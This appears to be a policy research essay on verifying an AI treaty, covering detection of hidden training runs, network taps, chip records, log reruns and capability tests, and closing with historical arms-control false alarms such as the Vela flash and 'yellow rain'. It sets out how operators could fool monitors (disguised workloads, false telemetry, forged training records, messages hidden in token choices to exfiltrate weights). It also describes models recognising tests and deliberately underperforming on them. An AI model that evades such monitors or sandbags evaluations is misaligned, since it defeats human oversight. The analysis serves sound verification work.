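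An operator with 100,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year using only 314 of them, if those chips worked at peak speed throughout. This is the hardest case for the verifier. With one copy every ten days and monthly inspections, the verifier would have to examine about 63 chips a month, or 771 a year, for a 90% chance of finding one that took part. A single month's sample would have only a 17% chance. If the operator instead used 10,000 chips and finished in under twelve days, the next monthly sample would have about a 99% chance of catching the run, but only after the model had been trained.

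Shavit estimated that watching for runs of this size worldwide would take 232 inspectors, at a time when the IAEA had 280. He assumed a world stock of AI chips equivalent to 30 million H100s. By the same formula, the 200 million that Plan A projects for the start of 2029 would need about 1,500 inspectors.

Sampling is the easy part of the scheme, which also needs chips whose records the operator can't falsify and training records it can't forge. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or simulating the climate, so he would have exempted some chips from monitoring. Researchers ran several experiments in 2026 to try to tell such workloads apart.

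### Telling training from other work

In a training step, the chip runs the model forwards, as in inference, and then backwards to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. Going backwards takes about twice as many operations as going forwards, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per word fragment as inference. When many chips train together, they also stop about once a second to exchange corrections, so their power draw falls and rises regularly and large amounts of data pass between them.

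*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a statistical classifier to separate training from other work. On runs it had not seen, the classifier recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. However, more than 60% of the recorded runs were training, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. If one job in 1,000 at a real site were training, only about 3% of alarms would be correct.

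They then spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the classifier on the disguises. It learned to recognise every disguise it was shown, but it caught between 43% and 87% of training hidden by new disguises from someone who had studied its inner workings. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, partly by using the traffic between the chips. This result matters more for a treaty because a large run needs many chips, but the biggest machines in the test had eight.

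These figures depend on genuine readings, but an operator controls the software that collects them and could report false ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

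Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each time with a classifier trained on only the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of them but 48% to 88% under the fourth, in which training filled too little of the recording to change its overall statistics. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the parameters change raised detection to 98% or more. They set the rule to cause no false alarms on the calibration recordings, but it caused some on recordings held back for testing. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a violator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time, which a state with spare chips might accept.

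Even power readings can reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters. But their own classifier's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95% when they cut the rate from 10 million readings a second to about 38,000. A verifier could therefore install a slower sensor, which would probably reveal less.

### Comparing a chip with its declaration

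A verifier can also record what the declared work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Scher and Thiergart outlined this approach, and Kimpson (2026) tested it in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it was idle and while it served a small language model, then hid 188 episodes of training among periods of serving. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, although it was built without any examples of training.

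The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to respond only when many chips triggered alarms together. The chip served the model for only about half an hour of that time and was otherwise idle. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was serving the model, but that period was so short that the true rate could still be about six an hour.

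An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but not necessarily prohibited. The alarm sounded almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. The monitor also flagged all the lawful work of reading users' prompts when Kimpson left that activity out of the reference recordings. Such omissions are easy to notice. Including training in the reference recordings is more dangerous, because the monitor then raises no alarm for hidden training. The method therefore assumes that the verifier can be sure what the chip was doing during those recordings. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training, chosen to look as much like the declared work as possible.

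Putting a sensor on every chip would be a large installation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead considers a single meter for a whole facility. Its detector tracks the once-a-second rhythm of training as it drifts. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only making the rhythm extremely irregular often defeated it. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector caught 87% of such runs, with false alarms on about 0.1% of honest ones. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

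Lawful work may produce a similar rhythm, including large batches of inference, a chip's own power management and small training runs that a treaty might permit. The detector also depends on the swings in power reaching the meter. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth them out, and an honest operator might want to do this because such swings are a problem for the electricity grid. Above all, the data were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements but had not checked their model of inference against a real facility.

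### Recording what chips exchange

Baker and colleagues propose copying a data centre's network traffic with taps that both sides have vetted. Analysts would then compare the traffic with the work the operator has declared. If the operator claims to be serving a certain model, the analysts could run that model on a sample of the recorded inputs and check that its outputs match the recorded ones.

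Taps collect far more sensitive material than power meters do, including customers' questions and pieces of the model. The comparison would therefore have to run on the jointly trusted cluster, with only the verdict leaving it. False alarms could occur when a cable loses data or when the operator moves a job to other machines after a chip fails, because the traffic would no longer match the declaration. Taps also miss work that stays inside one server and data that travels by a path without a tap. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that suitable taps still had to be designed and manufactured, and that a method was still needed for showing that a recording contains only the claimed work.

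MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how to stop data from bypassing the taps. The operator's chips would sit in sealed groups, connected to each other and to the outside world only by monitored cables. Blocking every possible leak would be very expensive, so the proposal is to reduce leaks to a few kilobits per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, moving it from one group to another would take about three and a half years.

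Training one model across several groups through such a leak would be just as impractical. Methods for training at scattered sites need connections of up to 100 megabits per second, 20,000 times faster than the leak's 5 kilobits per second. Small files could still get through, because even that speed adds up to 54 megabytes a day, enough for a great deal of text or program code.

The limit also does not restrict what happens inside a group. A sealed group of 800 H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in a year without exchanging data with other groups. To enforce a cap at that level, the verifier would need smaller groups or some check within each one. Smaller groups cost more to seal, and more of the lawful traffic would have to pass through the taps, because efficient inference often splits work between groups of machines.

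MIRI estimates that the materials for its example would cost less than 1% as much as the chips. The estimate comes from a three-week study whose approach nobody has tried in a real data centre. According to the study, it is uncertain whether inspectors would find everything a state had hidden in equipment, even if they took it apart.

### Records that chips keep themselves

The memory copies in Shavit's scheme depend on security features inside the chip. Secure boot lets a chip run only software that carries an approved digital signature. With attestation, the chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of what it is running, which a verifier can check remotely. Cloud companies already use some of these features to protect their customers. The operator's code and data could stay encrypted throughout.

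Protecting customers from hackers is easier than protecting a record from the chip's owner. Shavit notes that hardware specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections. He expects most such attacks to damage the chip visibly, so his inspectors would look for tampering as well as read the records. An honest operator could then come under suspicion after a clumsy repair or a chip failure that erased the log.

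A verifier may also distrust the chip's supplier, a problem Baker and colleagues warn about. A Chinese verifier, for example, would have good reason to ask whether an American chip's security features contained a backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing chip designs and comparing scans of finished chips with them, but list this among the unsolved problems.

The best-known proposal for new hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant unit that would check a chip's work against agreed rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as still at an early design stage. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also depends on hardware of this kind. It needs readings that the operator cannot alter, a signed channel to send them through, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

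### Rerunning parts of a declared run

When inspectors ask for the record behind a hash, the operator has to supply the run's settings, its training data in order, and copies of the model saved at intervals. Repeating the whole run to check the record would take as much computation as the original, but partial re-execution takes less. The verifier picks pairs of consecutive copies at random, starts from the earlier one, trains on the data listed for that stretch, and compares the result with the later one. To protect the operator's secrets, the re-execution would take place on a jointly guarded cluster, and the verifier would see only hashes of the record outside it.

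The two results will not match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently each time and the differences grow. The verifier therefore accepts a result within some tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, honest operators will fail the test, and if it is too loose, a forged record can pass. Crashes and lost files can also leave gaps in an honest record.

The share of a training run that a verifier must rerun depends on how many segments the operator divides it into. As calculated earlier, if ten of 1,000 segments are false, the verifier needs to rerun 206 for a 90% chance of picking a false one. That adds about a fifth to the computation needed for training, and Shavit thinks operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. If the same run had 100,000 segments and the same 1% were false, rerunning 230 would be enough, which adds about 0.2%. But the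 operator would have to store 100,000 copies of the model, each of which may take up terabytes.

Detecting a forgery is the harder problem. Researchers first developed this kind of test, called proof of learning, to settle who owned a model, but others soon found ways to fool it. A treaty verifier faces a stronger opponent, who knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the training cost. Shavit wants a test that nearly always accepts a true record and nobody can fool without a prohibitive amount of computing. In 2023 he knew of no method that provably met this standard.

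He suggests some rules that would make forgery harder. If every run had to start from weights generated by a known procedure, an operator could not present one long run as several short ones. Operators could also register a hash of their settings and data before training starts. Anyone planning to cheat would then have to invent a false record without knowing what the chips would later copy from memory. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

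### Does declared work fill the time?

A successful rerun shows that the declared work is genuine, but the same chips may also have done other work. Compute accounting is a way to check for this extra work. It can use power readings, which reveal little about what the chips computed.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. As Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the cost depends on the chip's voltage, the number format and even the values it multiplies, all of which the operator controls. The verifier has to allow for the most energy that the declared work could honestly have used. If the work actually used less, the difference could have powered hidden computing. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the most that could be hidden, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

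h × (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden one. Suppose declared work takes up 40% of capacity, its energy cost lies somewhere between 1 and 1.5 units per operation, and hidden operations cost 1 unit. Hidden work could then amount to 20% of capacity. If the verifier reran the declared work and found that its cost must lie between 1 and 1.1, the figure would fall to 4%. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which may set a lower limit.

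On Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than declared work. This worst case may not be achievable, but a schedule they constructed did hide work equal to 0.41 times capacity. With reruns and the strictest further restrictions on the operator, the worst case fell to 0.059 times capacity.

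Even 0.059 of peak capacity leaves room for a serious violation. At a site with 10,000 H100s, it would add up to 10²⁵ operations in about six and a half months. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work really took place, so the measurement errors discussed earlier would add to the 0.059. This kind of accounting could limit how fast a hidden run proceeds at a known site, but it could not show that there was no hidden run.

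The energy test raises an alarm only when total energy use is too high, so idle chips don't set it off, but a crash that forces an operator to repeat a day's work might. If the verifier counts time instead, idle chips and inefficient software become a problem, because both leave hours that the declared work doesn't explain. The verifier would need to know how fast each job could have run on those machines, and Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling as another open problem.

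### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and a developer can do it on different chips from those that adjust the model's parameters. A classifier applied to a chip that writes answers would correctly label its work as inference, even though the chip was contributing to a training run.

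The experiments offer only indirect evidence on detecting reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded several forms of training, but not this one. Rahman and Tajdari included disguises that mixed training with inference, some of them using a model that learned as it ran. Their existing classifier caught only 48% to 57% of these disguises. After retraining, it caught 87% to 100% of the ones it had not been shown. False alarms are also likely, because a company that generates and scores thousands of answers to test a finished model is doing something very similar to reinforcement learning without training anything.

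*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as the two become more alike. A cap would have to specify which operations count. A run that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations, four-fifths of them to generate answers, is twice a cap of 10²⁵ if every operation counts, but well under it if only the operations that adjust parameters do.

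Reinforcement learning also weakens the training record. Shavit points out that developers cannot register their data in advance when the model generates the data during training. They could perhaps register each batch of answers as it appears, before training on it. The verifier would then have to regenerate the answers as well as rerun the training, and the answers are normally partly random. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to make inference repeatable for this purpose.

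Checks that don't rely on recognising training should work better. If a chip serves a fixed model, copies of its memory would contain the same parameters every time, whereas in reinforcement learning the chips that generate text need updated parameters as the run proceeds. Honest companies also update their products, but much less often, and they could declare each change.

### Tests on a working cluster

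Nobody has shown any of this at the scale of a real data centre. The two studies of chip current used the same type of chip and the same company's test equipment, and both measured only one chip at a time. The facility study used simulated data, and its team says it plans to measure real training on many chips but does not yet have the hardware.

A trial on a working cluster would quickly improve the estimates of false alarms. Monitors would need to observe about three chip-years without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a chip doing permitted work causes fewer than one a year. A thousand chips would provide that in 26 hours if their errors were independent. The cluster should run the permitted work most likely to trigger false alarms, including scientific simulations, bulk testing of models and jobs that crash and restart. Even at one false alarm per chip per year, a site with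 10,000 chips would produce about 27 a day, so the trial should also measure how many a second check could clear.

To measure missed violations, the trial would need opponents who know how the monitors work and can change their methods as they go. Kimpson did not test against such opponents. They should attempt whole training runs, including reinforcement learning, and the verifiers should not know whether or when a run is under way. The trial should measure the extra resources needed to hide a run of a given size from all the checks together. If hiding it takes three times as many chips, a treaty can allow for that by setting its limits lower.

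A separate contest could test how hard training records are to forge. One team would receive the true record of a run and several times as much computing as the run used, then try to produce a false record that the verifiers accept. Varying the amount of computing would show how much a convincing forgery requires compared with the training itself. A state would make the same comparison before attempting a forgery.

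## Can a verifier tell which model is deployed and what it can do?

Besides limiting training, a treaty may set conditions for deploying AI models or cap their capabilities. To check either rule, the verifier has to know which model a company's servers are running and what that model can do. Engineers have made good progress on identifying the model. Measuring its capabilities is harder, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

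### Rerunning logged answers

The operator keeps a log of the questions its servers receive, the answers they return and the settings used for each answer. The verifier picks entries at random, runs the same questions through the declared model on a trusted machine, and compares the new answers with the logged ones. If another model produced the logged answers, the two sets should differ.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which is about companies that bill customers for one model and secretly serve another, warns that a dishonest provider might detect test questions and treat them differently. The verifier can prevent this by choosing log entries from ordinary traffic after the servers have answered, provided that nobody can alter the log.

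The rerun requires the operator's code and model, and the log contains customers' conversations. Scher and Thiergart think such code may become as sensitive to some governments as the location of their nuclear weapons. The comparison would therefore have to run on a jointly guarded cluster, as with partial re-execution of training.

### Why honest reruns differ

A language model writes one word fragment at a time. It scores every possible next fragment, and a program called a sampler picks one partly at random, favouring high scores. Two honest runs therefore normally produce different text. The verifier can remove this difference by recording the seed, the number from which the sampler generates all its random choices, and using it again when repeating the run.

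Small differences remain because chips round the result of every addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order can change with the type of chip, the version of the software, and the number of users' requests that a server handles together in a batch.

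These errors are tiny, but they can change which fragment the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same question 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different answers.

Once one fragment changes, the rest of the answer usually changes too. To avoid this, the verifier feeds the logged answer back into the model and checks, at each position, which fragment the model would have chosen given the logged text before it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is typically three to ten times faster than generating an answer from scratch.

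### How much difference to allow

Even with this method, a rule that every fragment must match would wrongly flag many honest operators. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that in honest reruns of four open models, only 0.4% to 1.75% of fragments differed, but 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference.

The size of the differences between the log and the rerun is more informative than their number. Karvonen and colleagues measured how far the logged fragment's score, with the seed's random numbers added, fell below that of the fragment the rerun preferred. The two scores are usually close if the declared model produced the log, but another model often produces fragments that the declared model would have scored much lower. They generated about a million fragments in each of nine set-ups for each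 of three models, and judged the method at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. With 300 fragments, the method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a version compressed to four bits per parameter. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 fragments.

The method detected all the changes when the verifier's equipment matched the operator's, but it worked less well when honest operators used different equipment. For one model, allowing two types of chip widened the range of honest results so much that the standard score missed the two smallest changes. The researchers also left one honest software package out of their main comparison, because its results differed from the others about as much as those of one violation they wanted to detect. Treaty parties would have to decide in advance which equipment and software count as honest, or give the verifier the same set-up as the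 operator.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the calculations behind an answer instead of the text. For every 32 tokens (word fragments), the operator saves a 258-byte record of the 128 largest numbers in the model's final layer, which rounding affects least. The verifier repeats the calculation and accepts the result if at most 38 of the 128 numbers are seriously mismatched. Honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 serious mismatches, while hidden changes to the model's instructions produced at least 67 and substituted models produced at least 125.

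Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses, but they chose the limit of 38 after examining error measurements from the same experiments. Even without that problem, seeing no false alarms in 400 prompts would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. Ong and colleagues also say that slight retraining of a model is much harder to detect than a substitution. This is a serious gap for a deployment rule, because a little extra training might remove a model's safeguards without changing most of its answers. A hostile state might also cause false alarms deliberately, by finding questions on which rounding errors grow unusually large and using them to make an honest rival fail the check.

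### Messages hidden in ordinary answers

Any tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. When two text fragments are almost equally likely, a dishonest server can choose between them to send information to someone who knows the code. The text looks ordinary, so it would pass the network taps described earlier. A party could use this to move pieces of a model from a monitored data centre to an uninspected site.

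Rinberg and colleagues studied the problem for a company whose server has been taken over by thieves. They found that more than one fragment is a real option at about 2% of positions. If there are two options at each of these, the server can hide one bit in every 50 fragments. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, checking the logs limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. They estimate that this would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its introduction. A verifier checking millions of fragments could face tens of thousands of false alarms at the first rate but only hundreds at the second.

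Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues limit the accumulation of false alarms over time. Their monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer, by more than 1 if the answer contains an unusual mismatch and by less than 1 if it doesn't. They set the multipliers so that an honest server's score does not rise on average. Like the stake of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game, that score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, the level at which the monitor raises an alarm. With an allowance for calibration errors, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The guarantee holds only while the questions, model and software resemble those used for calibration, so the verifier may have to recalibrate when an honest operator updates its software.

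When the dishonest server did not know the seed, the monitor caught it in all 1,000 simulated sequences, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. When the server knew the seed, results varied by model. Within the test's 250 answers, the monitor always caught one model that hid 0.026 bits per fragment but never caught another that hid 0.030 bits per fragment.

The second result is more relevant to a treaty, because an operator suspected of cheating would know its own seeds. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the logs are trustworthy and that data has no other way to leave. A company can arrange this on its own servers, but a foreign verifier would have to establish it. At 0.030 bits per fragment, stealing the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would be slow, taking about 30 billion answers of 600 fragments each. Small secrets could still get out,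 since a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 14 such answers.

### Exact reruns

Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that a verifier might fail to replicate even an honest party's work. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a MIRI study written with treaties in mind, Cankaya (2026) argues that most of the apparent noise in the results is repeatable. Reruns on Nvidia chips matched the original results to the last bit when the verifier knew the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how the operator had divided the work among chips, and the size of each batch. The exceptions came from programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya found such programs only in some compressed models.

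Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, so the verifier would not need to own the same hardware as the operator. The software matched every intermediate result in testing, but the test model had only 4 billion parameters and a simpler design than most frontier models.

If this works for large models, the verifier could require exact matches. If the seed were also recorded, variation in the outputs could no longer conceal hidden messages, and even slight retraining could cause a mismatch. Adding an undeclared request to a batch could also change the rounding, which would expose it. This last check would not always work, because batch size stopped affecting the processing of questions longer than about 4,000 fragments, and some newer software removes the effect entirely.

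The computing needed for this check looks manageable. If an operator falsifies one record in 1,000, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including a false one. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per fragment, Cankaya's figures imply that rerunning 3,200 records in a day would take at least 30 processors. False alarms would probably come from bad record-keeping, since an honest operator who logged the wrong software version could fail the check.

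Karvonen, Rinberg and Warr each worked on at least two of the three studies of seeded reruns, so those studies don't independently confirm one another. All these methods test only declared work, as reruns of training do, so the verifier would still need taps and compute accounting to detect a prohibited model whose answers the operator doesn't log.

### Checking a service from outside

A verifier without access to the servers can send questions to a public service and study the replies. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies tested a method that counts answers the declared model would be very unlikely to produce. An audit used 200 questions and cost less than 16 cents in service fees.

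The company tried the audit on 26 apparently honest services offering two open models. The highest false-alarm rate at any service was 6.9%. At that rate, a year of statistically independent monthly audits would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the audit detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It did worst when the substitute was an older release of the same model on the developer's own platform. There it caught none of the cases in one setting, and only 7% even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers.

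The auditor needs a copy of the declared model, so the method works for models that anyone can download but not for those companies keep secret, unless the treaty gives the auditor access. It is also better suited to finding a careless substitution than one made by a state that knows how the audit works.

### What a low test score shows

Under a capability ceiling, the verifier must also test the model. MIRI suggests using the chip's security features to confirm that the tested model is the deployed one, which would stop a party from submitting a weaker model for testing. A well-resourced state may be able to defeat these protections, which is also a weakness of other records that chips keep.

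Even when the verifier tests the right model, a high score is more informative than a low one. A high score is fairly strong evidence of ability, though a model that saw the answers during training can also get one, which would be a false alarm. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. It may also mean that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

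A model can score below its real ability on a test even without deception. Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon gets a low score on a test of that ability. If it refuses more often when it recognises a test, the score will understate what users could get from it. Testing a version without the refusal training would help, but the developer would have to supply it.

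### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Four open models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 78% and 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The leading commercial models also did well above chance. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not do so unprompted.

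Another measure is how often a model mentions being tested without a prompt to do so. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported such remarks in roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one behavioural evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because such remarks were so frequent that the results were unreliable. Counting these remarks probably understates how often models recognise tests, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

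The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on open models' answers. Much of this work concerns safe or honest behaviour, and none of these results show how often models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Any estimate of how often a verifier would miss violations of a capability ceiling therefore has to assume how often this happens.

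Suppose a treaty forbids models that can solve more than half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the verifier tests a model on 200 of them. The model can solve 70% of the tasks. The table shows what happens if it fails some of the tasks it can solve.

| Solvable tasks that the model fails because it recognises a test | Expected score | Chance that the verifier misses the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | almost none |
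| 10% | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 56% | 4% |
| 30% | 49% | 61% |
| 40% | 42% | 99% |

Slight underperformance hardly matters for a model this far above the ceiling, but moderate underperformance hides the violation almost completely. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not help, because underperformance is a systematic error. In the case shown in the last row, a verifier that used 2,000 tasks would be even more certain of the wrong answer.

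If a model mentioned testing in 9% of tasks and failed all of those, the verifier would still catch it. The results from *EvalDetectBench* allow for a worse case, in which a model could tell tests from real use with 80% accuracy on that benchmark's measure. If the model's levels of suspicion follow one bell curve for tests and another of equal width for real work, and it mistakes 10% of real work for tests, it will recognise about 46% of tests. Failing every task it took for a test would hide the violation almost every time, but the model would also fail a tenth of its real work. If it failed only half of the tasks it took for tests, the verifier would miss the violation about one time in seven.

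A verifier could reduce this error by altering the model's internal calculations, which requires access to its parameters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which such changes made a model behave more as it does in real use. A verifier could also check the logs. If a model regularly solves problems for customers that it fails in tests, the low scores are suspect. This check works better for programming than for weapons design, which customers rarely ask for and the model may refuse to do.

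### Models used inside the company

All these tests can miss the most capable model if the verifier examines only public products. Companies use models internally, including to speed up their own AI research, and may do so before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this use is "upstream" of public release, because it shapes which systems the company builds next and how quickly. A verifier who waits for release may therefore test a model only after it has helped develop its successor, or may never test it if the company doesn't release it.

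*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies organise internal use of their models, and cites experts who see a potential loophole in existing rules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds one such loophole in rules that regulate "deployment" but exempt "research". A company could classify a system as research even if hundreds of its engineers use it every day.

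A treaty could close this gap by applying to every model that runs on declared chips, whoever uses it. The verifier would then sample internal answers along with public ones. If a prohibited model produced one in every 1,000 logged answers, a sample of 3,200 would have the same 96% chance of including at least one. The chance would be zero if the log covered only the public service.

A rule this broad would also cause false alarms. Developers routinely run unfinished models to see how training is going, and if each one required a declaration and a test, honest companies would often break the rule by accident. The treaty could instead require a test once a model has done a set amount of internal work, with operations used for routine checks counted separately. Inspectors would then have to tell routine checks from productive use, but the two can overlap, since a company that has a model write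 software as a test may well keep the software.

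## How states have handled uncertain evidence and how much error they accept

The verifier of an AI treaty would eventually get a result that could indicate a violation but could also have an innocent explanation. Governments have faced such results in arms control for decades, and their responses are the best available evidence of how much error states will accept.

The essay *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification. In one, the IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme remains civilian. In the other, arms control between rivals, the parties themselves judge whether what they observe fits the agreement. In most of the cases below, a single government both collected the evidence and judged it.

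### False and unresolved alarms

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash in or near the South Atlantic. A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball, then lets the light through again. Israel and South Africa, the main suspects, had both joined the 1963 treaty that bans such tests.

American experts disagreed about the flash. In October 1979, a panel of scientists sponsored by the CIA thought a nuclear test was likely, according to findings published in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016). A White House panel judged a test unlikely, partly because the satellite's two light sensors had recorded different strengths. The White House panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight. According to History News Network,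 a senior intelligence official dismissed the White House panel's study as a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations". Documents from the National Security Archive (2006) show that many other officials and scientists disagreed with the study.

Nobody could inspect the site, because the signal might have come from anywhere in a 3,000-mile area, and aircraft that searched for radioactive debris found none. A memorandum from the US Director of Central Intelligence (1979) considered who might have carried out a test. It didn't assess whether there had been one, because the National Security Council had asked the analysts to assume so. *The Vela Incident* reports that Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer found the flash consistent with a nuclear explosion in 2017, but the case remains open. At least one state escaped any penalty if there was a test, while a false alarm would have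 done little harm because the United States never formally accused anyone.

The American government was much less cautious about "yellow rain". In September 1981 the Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. The alleged victims were Hmong resistance fighters and villagers in Laos, and Khmer Rouge soldiers and villagers in Cambodia (Meselson and Robinson, 2008, *The Yellow Rain Affair*). The evidence was eyewitness accounts and samples of a yellow residue, some of which appeared to contain mould toxins.

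Two weeks before the speech, Richard Burt, a State Department official, had asked a scientist to prepare a report on the evidence for publication. She protested that this would be "ill advised" because nobody had confirmed the tests, but Burt overruled her, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). In 1983 Thomas Seeley, a honeybee expert at Yale, identified the residue as bee droppings. The samples contained hollow pollen grains, which bees leave behind when they digest the protein inside, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science. The toxins were also about as common on other plants in the region. *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces* describes how Seeley and the biochemist Matthew Meselson were caught in a shower of bee droppings that left about 200 spots per square metre in five minutes.

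Time reported that an American team sent to investigate had found no proof of an attack and that some witnesses had taken back their stories. The US government never formally withdrew the charge, and some Hmong survivors and researchers still reject the bee explanation. The episode damaged the credibility of American evidence about Soviet weapons. Officials could have avoided much of the damage by finding out how often ordinary leaves test positive before they published a positive test.

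The next alarm came on 16 August 1997, when seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a year earlier. American analysts already knew of activity at the site, and officials said the tremor looked like an explosion. Further data placed it under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. A smaller tremor had followed from about the same place a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. In early November the CIA announced that outside experts had concluded that the event was almost certainly not nuclear.

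Neither clue was unusual by itself, since crews often worked at the test site and seismic stations record thousands of small tremors a year. Because the two occurred together, a violation looked more likely than it was. The alarm lasted eleven weeks, during which President Clinton sent the test-ban treaty to the Senate. The Senate rejected it in 1999, and one of the opponents' arguments was that nobody could verify it. No one can say whether the false alarm changed any votes.

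Only one of the four alarms led to an inspection of the suspected site. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and help building two reactors. In August 1998 the press reported that American intelligence had found a large underground complex under construction at Kumchang-ri and suspected it would hold a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. It admitted an American team in May 1999 after Washington promised more food aid, though American officials denied that the aid was payment.

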